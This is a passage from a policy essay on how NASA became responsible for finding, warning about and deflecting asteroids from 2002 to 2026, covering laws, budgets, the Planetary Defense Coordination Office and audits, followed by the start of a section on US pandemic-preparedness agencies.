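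NASA came close to meeting all five conditions for owning the search for large asteroids in 2002. Weiler was accountable for the search, it had a budget of a little under $4 million a year, NASA was able to carry it out, and the subcommittee was checking on progress. The legal duty is less clear. Accounts date the directive to 1994, 1995 or 1998, and the 1994 text that Morrison reprinted comes from the House version of a bill and applies only "to the extent practicable." NASA reached the goal at the end of 2010, two years late.

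For the rest of the hazard, no agency met even the first condition. When Weiner asked what would happen if astronomers found an object on course for the Earth, Weiler described a voluntary review by an international group of astronomers, who would post the result on a website. He named no American official they would tell, and did not address what anyone would do next. NASA's official history, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022), seems to take a similar view of the period. It dates the agency's responsibility for defending the planet to 2016.

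### Which motives fit the record

Competition for science money is the best-supported explanation, because it appears at every stage. Huntress worried about it in 1993, and NASA gave tight budgets as its reason in 1995. Astronomers who competed for the same small pool of grants complained that the asteroid search was not basic research. In 2002 the advocacy group ProSpace told the subcommittee that NASA had cut other research because Congress ordered the search without adding money for it. Scientists, it said, feared that a bigger search would mean bigger cuts. By then Congress was providing $3.5 million a year, which paid for the existing search and little else. Spending remained below $4 million as late as 2009, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of the official history. An agency that seeks larger budgets, as in Niskanen's account,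 would also have refused on these terms. Nobody offered NASA a generous budget for the smaller asteroids, so we cannot know whether money alone would have changed its mind.

Mission fit also mattered, although Weiler's argument about it was weak, because NASA's founding law allowed it to work from the ground and it often did. In practice, NASA defended a distinction between science and protection. Weiler wrote that scientists had little interest in sending probes to the smaller asteroids, so a survey of them would probably not help NASA's missions. That is a sensible way for a science agency to rank a telescope, but it doesn't account for the protection the telescope might give people.

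Ridicule helps explain NASA's reluctance in 1993 much more than its reluctance in 2002. After a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, members of both parties criticized NASA for doing too little, and Weiler was happy to take credit for the asteroid search.

The evidence for blame avoidance is thin. An agency that mainly feared blame would not have accepted a numerical target with a deadline, as NASA did in 1998. But the target covered finding asteroids, the part of the job that is easiest to count. Morrison told the subcommittee that astronomers can measure their progress by the share of detections that are already in the catalog, which is about half when the search is half done. No comparable measure exists for readiness to deflect an asteroid.

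The hearing also showed the kind of questions an owner would face. Gordon asked what had gone wrong in July, when news reports put an asteroid on a collision course for 2019. The error was the reporters', since astronomers had never rated the odds above about 1 in 60,000. Weiner asked why nobody had noticed another asteroid until three days after it passed. It was far smaller than those the search was meant to find. Officials seldom admit that they want to avoid such questions, so their silence about blame is little evidence of whether they feared it.

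NASA may also have been right to wait. Weiler wanted a study before anyone bought a telescope, and the agency had appointed a team to report by June 2003. In his prepared testimony, however, he said the team would not consider changing the search goal. He did not say until his written answers after the hearing that it would assess whether further search was needed.

Worden had expected the agencies to argue over who should pay for the next telescope. He told Gordon, "Sometimes you pass the hat. And sometimes Congress tells us what to do." In 2005 Congress told NASA to find the smaller asteroids.

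## Asteroids, 2005 to 2016: how NASA was made responsible

The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act ordered NASA to search for near-Earth objects. Congress named it after the member who had pressed NASA about asteroids in the 1990s, and it became law on December 30, 2005, as part of a NASA authorization act. Two more laws followed in 2008 and 2010, then a letter from the White House, and in January 2016 NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO). The White House had given NASA the job of warning about impacts, and the budget for the search had grown fivefold, before an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, the event with which a common account of the office begins. At that point, nobody had settled who would be responsible for stopping an incoming asteroid.

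### Three laws and their verbs

In the 2005 act, Congress ordered NASA's administrator to "plan, develop, and implement" a survey of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across. *National and Commercial Space Programs*, in the U.S. Code, sets the goal of cataloging 90 percent of them within 15 years, by the end of 2020. Holdren later put the chance of an impact by an asteroid of that size at about 1 in 30,000 a year.

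The act also amended NASA's founding law. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) quotes the clause, in which Congress declared that the country's welfare and security required NASA's "unique competence" to "be directed to detecting, tracking, cataloguing, and characterizing" asteroids and comets "in order to provide warning and mitigation" of the hazard. After this, NASA could hardly argue, as Edward Weiler had in 2002, that a larger ground-based search was another agency's responsibility.

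Mitigation can mean anything that reduces the harm, from evacuating a city to pushing the asteroid off course. The clause requires NASA only to make observations, and it mentions mitigation as the reason for them. On deflection, Congress asked NASA only for an "analysis of possible alternatives." The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) describes the law more broadly, as an instruction to "develop mitigation strategies." Even on that reading, the law didn't require anyone to carry out a strategy.

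The act gave NASA a year to recommend a way of doing the survey and to propose a budget. NASA sent its report in March 2007, at least two months late, with no recommendation and no cost estimate. It told Congress that because of budget constraints it "cannot initiate a new program at this time." The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2007) adds that NASA planned to go on spending $4.1 million a year through 2012. The team behind a large telescope then awaiting approval estimated that it could complete the survey in 12 years for about $125 million:

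125 ÷ 12 ≈ $10.4 million a year

That was two and a half times the budget of the whole program. Congress had authorized the survey without appropriating money for it, so NASA had a legal duty it could fulfill only by cutting something else.

The *NASA Authorization Act of 2008* then gave the director of OSTP, the White House science office, two years to develop a policy for notifying agencies of a threat. By the same deadline, the director had to recommend who should be responsible for protecting the United States from an object expected to hit the Earth and for "implementing a deflection campaign." Of the three laws, only this one addressed who would carry out a deflection, and the recommendation it required would not be binding.

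The third law, of October 11, 2010, was more strongly worded. According to the U.S. Code, OSTP was to "implement" the notification policy before September 30, 2012, and "assign" one or more agencies responsibility for "protecting the United States" and for dealing with other countries about the danger. But the law no longer mentioned a deflection campaign. Its drafters may have thought that protecting the country obviously included deflection. That reading is open to dispute, because evacuation also protects people and Congress had listed protection and deflection separately only two years before.

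### The letter of October 2010

Holdren, who directed OSTP, wrote to the House and Senate committees on October 15, 2010, the deadline set by the 2008 law. He wrote that NASA would gather information from astronomers and notify FEMA's operations center, the military's space operations center, the State Department and the White House. FEMA would warn state and local officials, and the State Department would notify other countries. Clark Chapman, who had criticized FEMA in 1998, called this the government's most detailed consideration of its response so far, according to *White House Response on Asteroid Threat* (2010), a reprint of a Space.com article.

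Holdren did not choose an agency to deflect an asteroid. He wrote that the government's assessment of the options was "at an early stage of development and not yet ready for implementation." NASA would lead further analysis with the Defense Department, FEMA and others, and new information might lead to "different philosophies on agency roles." SpacePolicyOnline, a news site, concluded in *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats* that the larger question remained unsolved. Some coverage overstated NASA's new role, but Reich reported in *NASA to lead global asteroid response* that Holdren was much vaguer about deflection than about notification. She quoted former astronaut Tom Jones, who wanted OSTP to revisit the question as NASA tested the technology.

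Experts disagreed about how to deflect an asteroid, and this was a reasonable argument for waiting to choose an agency, since the right agency depends on the method. In its 2007 report, NASA had judged that a nuclear explosion near an asteroid would be 10 to 100 times as effective as the non-nuclear alternatives. Critics replied that NASA had concentrated on unusual cases, and that more than 99 percent of the smaller, more common threats would need no nuclear explosive. If the critics were right, NASA could probably do most of the work with its own spacecraft. The departments of Energy and Defense would have to supply the explosive if NASA was right, and they might then expect to be in charge. However, an agency can be made responsible for choosing a method before anyone knows which is best, and Congress had found in 2008 that dealing with a threatening object takes decades and that decision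 procedures must be in place "well before a collision threat becomes known."

Holdren's 2010 letter answered a law that asked for a recommendation, but it seems to have served as the assignment too. When he testified in March 2013, six months after the deadline for assigning an agency, he described both laws and cited the letter as the administration's answer. *Near Earth Object Program* (Johnson, 2015), a set of slides by the executive who ran NASA's asteroid program, gives the letter as the source of US policy. NASA's *Supporting Documents* page still lists the letter among its national policy documents.

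### Did later plans close the gap?

The National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates the science agencies, has since published three versions of a national plan, in 2016, 2018 and 2023, and a set of emergency protocols. A working group of agencies prepared the 2018 version, the *National Near-Earth Object Preparedness Strategy and Action Plan*. The group's name began "Deflecting and Mitigating" on one of Johnson's slides from 2015, but by 2018 it began "Detecting and Mitigating." The change may have been only a correction, but it matches what the government had actually assigned. According to its text, the 2018 plan should "inform the policy development process," and any funding would depend on the normal budget process.

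The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) covers notification thoroughly. NASA's administrator would contact a list of offices in order of priority, beginning with the National Security Council. The report adds that the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, might still need to be added to the list. The working group also clarified that NASA did not need White House approval before telling other agencies, which matters if an asteroid is only hours away. For deflection, the working group's task was to develop benchmarks for when to "recommend" a mission, the same verb that Congress had used in 2008.

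The most recent plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy and Action Plan for Near-Earth Object Hazards* (2023), aims to add capabilities across the government. The NASA Office of Inspector General counted 17 departments, agencies and offices with a role in it. Five of them share the goal of developing technology for reconnaissance, deflection and disruption: NASA, the Commerce and State departments, the Space Force, and the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration.

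The gap seems to have narrowed, but it is probably still open. The inspector general calls NASA the lead agency for planetary defense, and NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid in a 2022 test. If an asteroid threatened the Earth, a president would very likely turn to NASA first. That expectation has some value, but NASA can still decide how much to prepare, because a duty to develop technology does not require it to have a defense ready to use.

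### An office designed in 2010

Nine days before Holdren signed his letter, the NASA Advisory Council (2010) accepted a report from a task force on planetary defense. The task force expected the White House to give NASA the leading role and proposed an office for that role. A planetary defense officer would report directly to NASA's administrator, draw up a separate budget and distribute the money. The program would need $250 million to $300 million a year for a decade to finish the 140-meter search and test ways of deflecting an asteroid, then $50 million to $75 million a year.

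The task force insisted that this money have its own line in the budget and not come from NASA's science or exploration programs. Scientists had feared that kind of transfer in 2002, so the condition might have won over some people who had resisted a larger search.

Two of the seven members worked on the asteroid program. Lindley Johnson ran it from NASA headquarters, and Donald Yeomans managed its office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Their participation suggests that not everyone at NASA wanted to avoid the job. The science chiefs who testified before Congress in 1993 and 2002 had to pay for asteroid work out of budgets they wanted for other things, while the people who did the work were willing to do more if the money came with it. William Niskanen's theory of budget-seeking officials predicts this willingness, but Johnson and Yeomans may also have been willing because they knew better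 than almost anyone how much of the sky the search was missing.

NASA did not create the office for another five years. Meanwhile the program's budget grew tenfold, but its management did not change. The inspector general's staff audited the program in 2013 and 2014 and found one executive at headquarters with no dedicated staff. In fiscal 2013 he had overseen 64 grants, orders and other funding agreements, and he estimated that the program needed at least four to six full-time employees. The auditors thought he should have used contracts instead of some of the grants, because contracts would have given NASA more control over the work. He pointed out that the formal contracting process was hard to get through without staff.

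They also found that the agencies had largely not put Holdren's division of labor into practice. Four years after his letter, the program's managers said they would alert FEMA or the State Department to a coming impact, but they had no formal procedure or agreement with either. They also had none with the Defense and Energy departments in case the country needed a nuclear explosive.

In September 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General recommended a "formal NEO Program" with a strategic plan, a schedule and cost estimates. NASA could have followed this management advice without using the words "planetary defense," but by June 2015 Johnson was showing an organization chart for a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, with a planetary defense officer at the top, and NASA had approved the equivalent of 5.4 full-time staff. The auditors had given NASA a reason to reorganize, and Johnson had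 a design from the task force on which he had served.

NASA announced the office on January 7, 2016, and Johnson became its first planetary defense officer. JPL's *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* (2016) describes this as formalizing an existing program. The office would supervise all of NASA's asteroid searches, issue warnings, and help coordinate other agencies' responses. It had the name and job title that the task force had proposed but lacked much of the proposed authority. NASA placed it in the Planetary Science Division, inside the directorate that also pays for missions to the planets, so its head did not report directly to the administrator. Its budget of $50 million was at most a fifth of what the task force had wanted, and Congress did not write the office into law until 2022.

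### What Chelyabinsk changed

On February 15, 2013, an asteroid 17 to 20 meters wide exploded about 14.5 miles above Chelyabinsk. Astronomers had not seen it coming. The shock wave shattered windows over a wide area, injured about 1,600 people and caused roughly $30 million of damage, according to Johnson. On the same day, a larger asteroid that astronomers had been tracking passed close to Earth. The next month, a House committee called in Holdren and NASA's administrator, as Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* reported.

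People have understandable reasons to connect the Chelyabinsk explosion with the PDCO. When the head of NASA's science directorate announced the office, he mentioned the explosion as a reminder of the need for vigilance. The inspector general's staff started their audit seven months after the explosion and put a photograph of the meteor on the first page of their report, so the event may also have influenced NASA through the auditors.

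However, the official explanations give more weight to the advice. NASA's announcement traced the idea of a central office to the 2010 task force and also cited the 2014 audit. *NASA Establishes Planetary Defense Coordination Office*, SpacePolicyOnline's report, describes the office as partly a response to the audit. In 2025 the inspector general wrote that officials had used the 2014 recommendation "as justification to create the PDCO." This wording doesn't prove that the audit was the cause, because officials may look for a justification after they have decided what they want. But giving weight to the advice does fit the order of events, since the office was proposed more than two years before the explosion.

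The budget provides a separate test. US fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal 2013 had begun more than four months before the asteroid arrived.

| Fiscal year | Asteroid program | Type of figure | Source | Before or after Chelyabinsk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $4 million | Budget | NASA Office of Inspector General | Before |
| 2010 | $5.8 million | Starting point for the 2011 request | Reich | Before |
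| 2011 | $20.3 million | Request | Reich | Before |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Appropriation | JPL | Before |
| 2013 | $20.5 million | Request | Holdren | Before |
| 2014 | $40 million | Budget | NASA Office of Inspector General | After |
| 2015 | $40 million | Budget | Johnson | After |
| 2016 | $50 million | Budget | JPL | After |

The sources disagree on some details. JPL gives $4 million for 2010, while Reich gives $5.8 million. The difference may be money from another research account, which had added $1.9 million in 2009. The inspector general puts the jump to $20 million in 2011 and Johnson puts it in 2012, both before the explosion.

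Between 2009 and 2016 the annual budget rose by $46 million. Of that increase, $16.5 million, or 36 percent, came before the Chelyabinsk explosion, so the explosion could account for at most 64 percent of the rise. The budget multiplied by about five before the explosion and by less than two and a half afterwards.

In January 2013, a month before the Chelyabinsk explosion, NASA awarded the University of Hawaii $5 million over five years for ATLAS, a system of small telescopes that would scan the whole sky every night for asteroids about to hit the Earth. This grant fits the common story especially poorly, because it shows that NASA was already paying for short-term warning of small impacts before Chelyabinsk made the need obvious.

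### Astronauts as a reason to look for asteroids

Plans for human exploration, which had little to do with protection, may also have contributed to the early growth. In April 2010 President Obama announced that NASA would send astronauts to an asteroid by 2025, which required finding a suitable one. Holdren told Congress in 2013 that the search would help by "speeding the identification of potential targets," and that the mission would in turn produce information useful for defense. He had made a similar argument in his 2010 letter, writing that planning such a voyage would resemble planning a robotic deflection. JPL's history of the program's budget also mentions the astronaut goal between its figures of $4 million for 2010 and $20.4 million for 2012.

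The timing does not fit perfectly, because the administration sent Congress its fiscal 2011 request, with the first large increase, in February 2010, about ten weeks before Obama's announcement. But the same officials were planning both and could have had a crewed mission in mind when they wrote the budget. The National Research Council was also finishing its study of the asteroid hazard, which concluded that NASA lacked the resources to meet the 2020 goal. Any of these could have contributed to the increase.

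The doubling in 2014 is just as hard to attribute. The money arrived after Chelyabinsk, but by then NASA was also planning the Asteroid Redirect Mission, which would bring a small asteroid, or a boulder from a larger one, into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study. Staff of the asteroid program supported the mission, and Johnson's slides from 2015 include a table of ten candidate targets.

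How NASA spent the money helps somewhat to separate the motives. Astronauts did not need ATLAS or studies of how to protect the Earth from an impact, so the added money for those served planetary defense. NASA was spending about $1 million a year on such studies when the inspector general examined the program, and Johnson's budget for 2015 shows about $5 million. Most of the rest of the increase paid for finding, tracking and measuring asteroids, which serves defense and exploration equally well. The crewed mission therefore probably explains part of the rise, but these figures don't show how much.

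Chelyabinsk probably helped to double the budget and may have hastened the audit, but it did much less to change what the law required of NASA. The asteroid was far smaller than 140 meters, and Holdren warned the House committee that astronomers were unlikely to give more than a few weeks' notice of any object under 100 meters, including some that could destroy a city. A law written in response to the explosion would presumably have required NASA to search for objects that small. Four years after the explosion, Congress asked NASA to assess what it would take to look for them but left the goal at 140 meters.

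## NASA's planetary defense office since 2016: a named owner with few means

When NASA opened the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, it had five years left to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across. It missed the deadline, and by April 2025 astronomers had found only about 45 percent, according to a June 2025 audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General. The auditors credited NASA with substantial progress in warning, deflection and cooperation with other agencies, but they thought the office was too small and too weakly organized for its work. The 2014 audit had found much the same about the program that preceded the office.

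### A warning rule and a test of deflection

A NASA policy directive dated January 2017 set out the notification procedure that the auditors had found missing in 2014. If an object wider than 10 meters has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth, the office prepares notices, and other NASA officials send them to the White House, Congress and other agencies.

NASA applied the rule in January 2025, when the odds that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on December 22, 2032 passed 1 percent. A telescope in the ATLAS network had discovered the asteroid the month before, and monitoring software at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had identified the possible impact. NASA notified officials in Washington and, as coordinator of an international warning network, the United Nations. By the end of February, further observations had shown that the chance of an impact was negligible.

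An agency afraid of blame should dread false alarms, and this one made headlines around the world. Yet NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* presents the episode as evidence that the warning system is important. This was a mild test, since nobody had to evacuate a city. But a fixed threshold probably protects officials too, because they can point to the rule when someone asks why they raised the alarm.

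The office also funded the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), the first test of a way to deflect an asteroid. NASA launched the spacecraft in November 2021 and crashed it in September 2022 into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The collision changed Dimorphos's orbit. Researchers are still studying the results, and SpacePolicyOnline's *What’s Happening in Space Policy November 22-29, 2026* (2026) lists new images of Dimorphos from Hera, a European spacecraft, among the releases expected that week.

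DART tested only one method. NASA has not tried to pull an asteroid with the gravity of a nearby spacecraft, push one with a beam of ions, or deflect one with a nuclear explosion. In June 2025 it had no further deflection mission planned.

### How much did the office cause?

By September 2014, astronomers had found 24 percent of the 140-meter objects, so the known share nearly doubled in a little over ten years. The inspector general's staff attributed this largely to the office's work, but their own data cast doubt on this. Astronomers made 97 percent of the discoveries with ground-based telescopes, and the leading surveys are older than the office. The Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona was the world's most productive by 2005, and NASA had paid for ATLAS in 2013.

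The search did not speed up, either. Astronomers found nearly 500 of these objects in 2014 and about 400 in 2024. Unless the years between were much better than both, they could have found at least as many at their 2014 pace, before the office existed. The search budget barely changed. The office's observations program, which runs the search, had $41 million in fiscal 2025. The whole asteroid program had received $40 million in 2014, when a dollar bought more.

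The office may still have helped. The remaining objects are probably harder to find than those already cataloged, and the telescopes are aging, so even a slightly lower count could reflect good management. NASA might have spent less without the office, though nobody can observe that alternative. The evidence better supports the claim that the office sustained the search than the claim that it accelerated it.

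The office's influence is easier to see elsewhere. The warning rule followed within about a year of the office's creation, and NASA now has written agreements with four federal agencies. Joint exercises with FEMA, in which officials rehearse their response to an imaginary impact, began earlier, in April 2013. The idea behind DART also predates the office, since the 2010 task force had proposed testing ways to deflect an asteroid. But a directorate that chooses missions for their scientific value would probably not have paid for DART without a program dedicated to protection.

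### The office against the five conditions

NASA's legal duty became firmer in 2022. The authorization act that wrote the office into law also required NASA to prioritize NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids, and to report to Congress every year until it reaches the 90 percent goal. NASA therefore has a clear duty to search for asteroids and warn of them, but it still has no duty to deflect them.

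The office has a named official, but the position is weak. An acting planetary defense officer was running the office by December 2024, and Lindley Johnson retired in 2025. The post is not in the Senior Executive Service, the government's top rank of career managers, though this was common in NASA's Planetary Science Division, where only one of the four offices had a senior executive in charge in March 2025.

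A more serious problem is that the officer depends on people elsewhere in NASA. NASA's 2023 planetary defense strategy divides 42 tasks among many offices, and the auditors met officials who did not know that their office had a role or who was supposed to perform it. NASA had little or no way to measure progress on four of the strategy's eight goals. One goal was simply to increase NASA's contributions to international cooperation. The 90 percent target, by contrast, is specific enough that anyone can see NASA missed it.

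Staffing is the clearest failure. Since 2016 the office has averaged the equivalent of about 4.5 full-time employees, at the low end of what Johnson called the minimum in 2014. In May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant, a contractor, and part-time staff whose hours added up to about three full-time jobs. That count excludes the astronomers, orbit specialists and engineers who do most of the work at universities and NASA centers. They don't need a large headquarters to find asteroids, but they can't negotiate with the Energy Department or argue for next year's budget on NASA's behalf.

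The telescope takes a large share of the office's budget, leaving little for everything else. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), with the last column calculated by subtraction.

| Fiscal year | Planetary defense | NEO Surveyor | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, request | 304.2 | 266.3 | 37.9 |
| 2027, projection | 346.3 | 305.5 | 40.8 |
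| 2028, projection | 81.0 | 37.1 | 43.9 |

Nearly all the growth in spending since the office opened has gone to one spacecraft. Total spending would fall by about 77 percent in 2028, mainly because NASA would have finished building the spacecraft. Such a drop is normal at the end of a project, but it also means that NASA had no money set aside for another planetary defense mission.

NASA can search the sky, issue warnings and launch spacecraft, but the office can't make other agencies act. Its agreements with the Space Force, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation are not binding. This matters for radar, because a few minutes of observation can greatly reduce the uncertainty in an asteroid's orbit and allow astronomers to predict close approaches up to 400 years ahead. The Foundation's giant radar telescope at Arecibo, in Puerto Rico, collapsed in December 2020. That left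 NASA's Goldstone antenna in California, which can observe only 40 to 60 near-Earth objects a year because it is mainly used to communicate with spacecraft. NASA planned to take it out of service for maintenance from 2026 to 2028.

In 2023 the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, concluded in a study for NASA that a national radar facility could serve several agencies. But NASA doesn't develop ground-based facilities, the Foundation doesn't develop facilities for planetary defense, and two years later nobody had acted on the study. Edward Weiler had defended a similar division of labor in 2002. Creating the planetary defense office did not close the gap, because the office has no authority over the Foundation.

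Of the conditions, NASA best meets the one for an outside check. Besides the audits of 2014 and 2025, the inspector general recommended in 2020 that NASA ask Congress for enough money to finish the 140-meter survey. NASA committed funds to NEO Surveyor in fiscal 2023.

Internal reviews had less effect. NASA's technology and policy office drafted a study of planetary defense in July 2023 but never released it, because the office's staff expected resistance from NASA's leaders and science directorate. NASA announced in March 2025 that it was closing the office. The planetary defense staff wrote their own reform plan in September 2023. They wanted a deputy, an executive officer, a higher rank for their chief, and separate people to handle domestic and foreign partners. They discussed the plan with their superiors in March 2024, but nothing had changed by January 2025.

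On this evidence, the office by itself is closer to a nominal owner than a full one. NASA as a whole is closer to being the owner, at least of the search and the warnings, because it has the legal duty, the engineers and most of the money. The distinction matters when the office and the rest of NASA have different priorities.

### Protection inside a science directorate

NASA's planetary defense office belongs to the Science Mission Directorate, most of which exists to answer questions about the universe. Planetary defense is an applied science, intended to bring the public a practical benefit. The office is the only one of the four in the Planetary Science Division whose main product is not exploratory science.

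This difference affects funding because of how NASA chooses missions. Every ten years the National Academies ask planetary scientists to rank their priorities in a decadal survey, and NASA relies heavily on the result. Many of those scientists could expect discoveries from a mission to bring rocks back from Mars, while a catalog of asteroids would mostly improve the safety of people who have no part in the ranking. The National Academies noted in 2019 that planetary defense competes at a disadvantage for this reason, and an advisory group on asteroids and comets reported that NEO Surveyor had struggled to win selection because scientists did not value applied work. In a 2023 Pew survey, by contrast, six in ten Americans called monitoring dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA.

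The office's unusual structure makes matters worse. It manages research and has a flight project, but it is not a standard NASA program, which would have regular reviews and a formal plan listing its goals, costs and schedule. Having fewer rules gives the small team flexibility but also fewer occasions to show senior managers what it needs. Those managers told the auditors that they could not forecast funding without a detailed long-term plan. But the office could not write a realistic plan without knowing how much money to expect, and it had hardly anyone to write one.

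James Q. Wilson's argument about core tasks explains this record well. NASA no longer refused the work, as it had in 2002, but treated it as less important than exploration. This disadvantage may be shrinking. The decadal survey for 2023 to 2032 was the first to include planetary defense, and the auditors thought the field's standing within NASA was improving.

### A telescope that arrived late and cost more

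NEO Surveyor offers the best prospect of meeting the 2005 goal. At the average pace from September 2014 to April 2025, about 10.6 years, the search would need a long time to get from 45 to 90 percent:

(45 − 24) ÷ 10.6 ≈ 2 percentage points a year

(90 − 45) ÷ 2 ≈ 22 years, or about 2047

The new telescope should reach 90 percent after 10 to 12 years of operation. It will detect the heat that asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones that reflect little sunlight. It can also find some that the Sun's glare hides from telescopes on the ground. Heat gives a better estimate of size than visible light, in which a small, bright asteroid can look like a large, dark one. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a large new telescope in Chile, will also speed up the search, so the 2047 date reflects the old pace and isn't a forecast.

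The project began with a concept study in August 2016, and NASA repeatedly gave it less money than it needed. In fiscal 2023, for example, it received $90 million against an expected need of $174.2 million. In May 2021 NASA estimated the mission's full cost at $896 million to $991 million, with a launch in the first half of 2026. By November 2022 the figure was about $1.6 billion, with a launch by June 2028. Engineers had to postpone work on the spacecraft, and renegotiating the contracts added $136 million.

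The inspector general's staff blamed unstable funding for the increase of at least $600 million. That is probably the main cause, but some of the rise may reflect more cautious estimating. *NASA green-lights asteroid-hunting space telescope for 2028 launch* quotes NASA's explanation that the new commitment allowed for technical risks as well as uncertain budgets.

The planetary defense office has limited control even over the telescope. Another office in the division manages it and reports its progress to the planetary defense staff. The planetary defense officer therefore publicly represents a search whose success depends largely on a project that someone else runs.

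### From the audit to December 2026

The audit appeared during a fight over NASA's budget. The White House proposed cutting the agency's science spending by 47 percent for fiscal 2026. Congress rejected nearly all of the cuts, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026), an account from an advocacy group that campaigned against them. The spending bill became law on January 23, 2026 (National Academies, *2026 CJS Summary and Hidden Gems*).

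Congress provided $300 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested. In May 2026 the House appropriations committee approved another $283.7 million for fiscal 2027, which AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, describes as enough to keep the launch on schedule. If the final law matches that figure, the telescope will receive $583.7 million over the two years, slightly more than the $571.8 million in NASA's 2025 plan.

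NEO Surveyor may have been safe because it was nearly finished, rather than because planetary defense had an owner. The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* notes that the White House also funded two purely scientific missions that were close to launch. Kuper reports in *Next-gen NASA near-Earth asteroid telescope continues to progress* that engineers have attached the telescope to its base frame. In October 2026, technicians were inspecting the spacecraft's large sunshade, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026). The earliest launch date is September 2027, nine months before the deadline NASA set in 2022.

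Plans to visit the asteroid Apophis have been less secure. Apophis is about 370 meters wide and will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029 without hitting it. An object this large comes that close only about once in 7,500 years. NASA wants to redirect a spacecraft that has already collected samples from another asteroid to reach Apophis that June and record how the Earth's gravity has changed it. The White House proposed canceling the mission, OSIRIS-APEX, for fiscal 2026, but Congress gave it $20 million. The White House tried again for 2027, and the House committee again protected the mission, according to *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* (Kiraly, 2026). The planetary defense office neither funds nor manages the mission, although the results could help anyone who had to deflect a similar object.

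Staff have been harder to restore than funding. Roughly 4,000 employees left NASA under a government resignation program in 2025, and a hiring freeze was in force when the auditors asked about strengthening the planetary defense office. The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, September 2026* (2026) reports that NASA was about to award its fewest new science grants in 15 years even though its funding had held steady, and suggests that a loss of administrative staff may be one reason. The figures cover basic research in general, so they don't show that asteroid surveys lost grants. But the planetary defense office pays for much of its work through grants and has very few staff to manage them.

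NASA accepted five of the inspector general's six recommendations in full. It partly accepted the sixth, a review of whether the network of antennas that communicates with distant spacecraft can handle NEO Surveyor's data. Demand for the network sometimes exceeds capacity by as much as 40 percent. The telescope will need about two hours of transmission a day and can store only about four days of observations. The telescope's managers worry that crewed flights to the Moon will get priority, although the network's managers told the auditors they did not share this concern.

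NASA qualified some of its promises. It would plan the future of the older telescopes with the National Science Foundation "to the extent practical" and if Congress provided the money. It would support NEO Surveyor while keeping a balanced science portfolio, a goal that had worked against the telescope before. NASA promised a better management structure for the office by March 31, 2026, and the plan for the older telescopes by November 30. Its long-range roadmap for planetary defense is due on March 31, 2027, six months before the start of the fiscal year in which it expects spending to fall by three-quarters.

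## Pandemic preparedness: many agencies, and a coordinating office created and emptied

NASA's planetary defense office is small, but it belongs to an agency that can build most of what the job needs. No single agency could do the same for pandemics, because watching for outbreaks, developing vaccines, storing masks and closing schools are different kinds of work. In the United States, different bodies handle these tasks, many of them in state governments. Before COVID-19, ownership was clearly divided among them. In 2022 Congress created a small White House office to coordinate the federal part, but by the summer of 2025 it had no staff.

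### Who held which part

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, tracked diseases, ran reference laboratories and advised doctors and the public. It could hold travelers who arrived with certain infections. But the states hold most public health powers inside the country, so the CDC could usually only give advice on whether to close a school or isolate a patient.

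In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Congress gave the same department a second body for emergencies, led by an Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR). The initials refer to both the official and the organization. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) notes that Congress renewed the law in 2013 and 2019, each time with changes prompted by the latest emergencies. The assistant secretary is the health secretary's principal adviser on such emergencies and, under the U.S. Code, can deploy federal medical staff. One division of ASPR pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have few ordinary buyers.

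ASPR came closest to owning the risk, since it had a legal duty, a Senate-confirmed head, and its own money. But the assistant secretary answered to the health secretary and had no authority over the CDC, let alone another department.

| Body | Its part before 2020 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | Disease tracking, laboratory tests, advice | Could seldom compel anyone inside the country |
| ASPR | Medical supplies, new vaccines and drugs, medical teams | Could not direct the CDC or other departments |
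| FEMA | Logistics and disaster aid | Expected the health department to lead in an epidemic |
| Defense Department | Vaccine research, overseas laboratories, help for civilian agencies | Put the needs of the armed forces first |
| National Security Council | Bringing departments together and settling disputes | Had no supplies or programs, and each president could reorganize it |

Under this division, so many people contributed to the shortage in the national stockpile of medical supplies that no one official could fairly answer for it. President Obama drew on the stockpile for swine flu and Ebola, and Republicans in Congress blocked the money to refill it, according to TIME. President Trump did not try to replenish it during his first three years in office. The CDC managed the stockpile until 2018, when ASPR took over. By April 2020, the government had handed out 90 percent of the stockpile's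 supplies.

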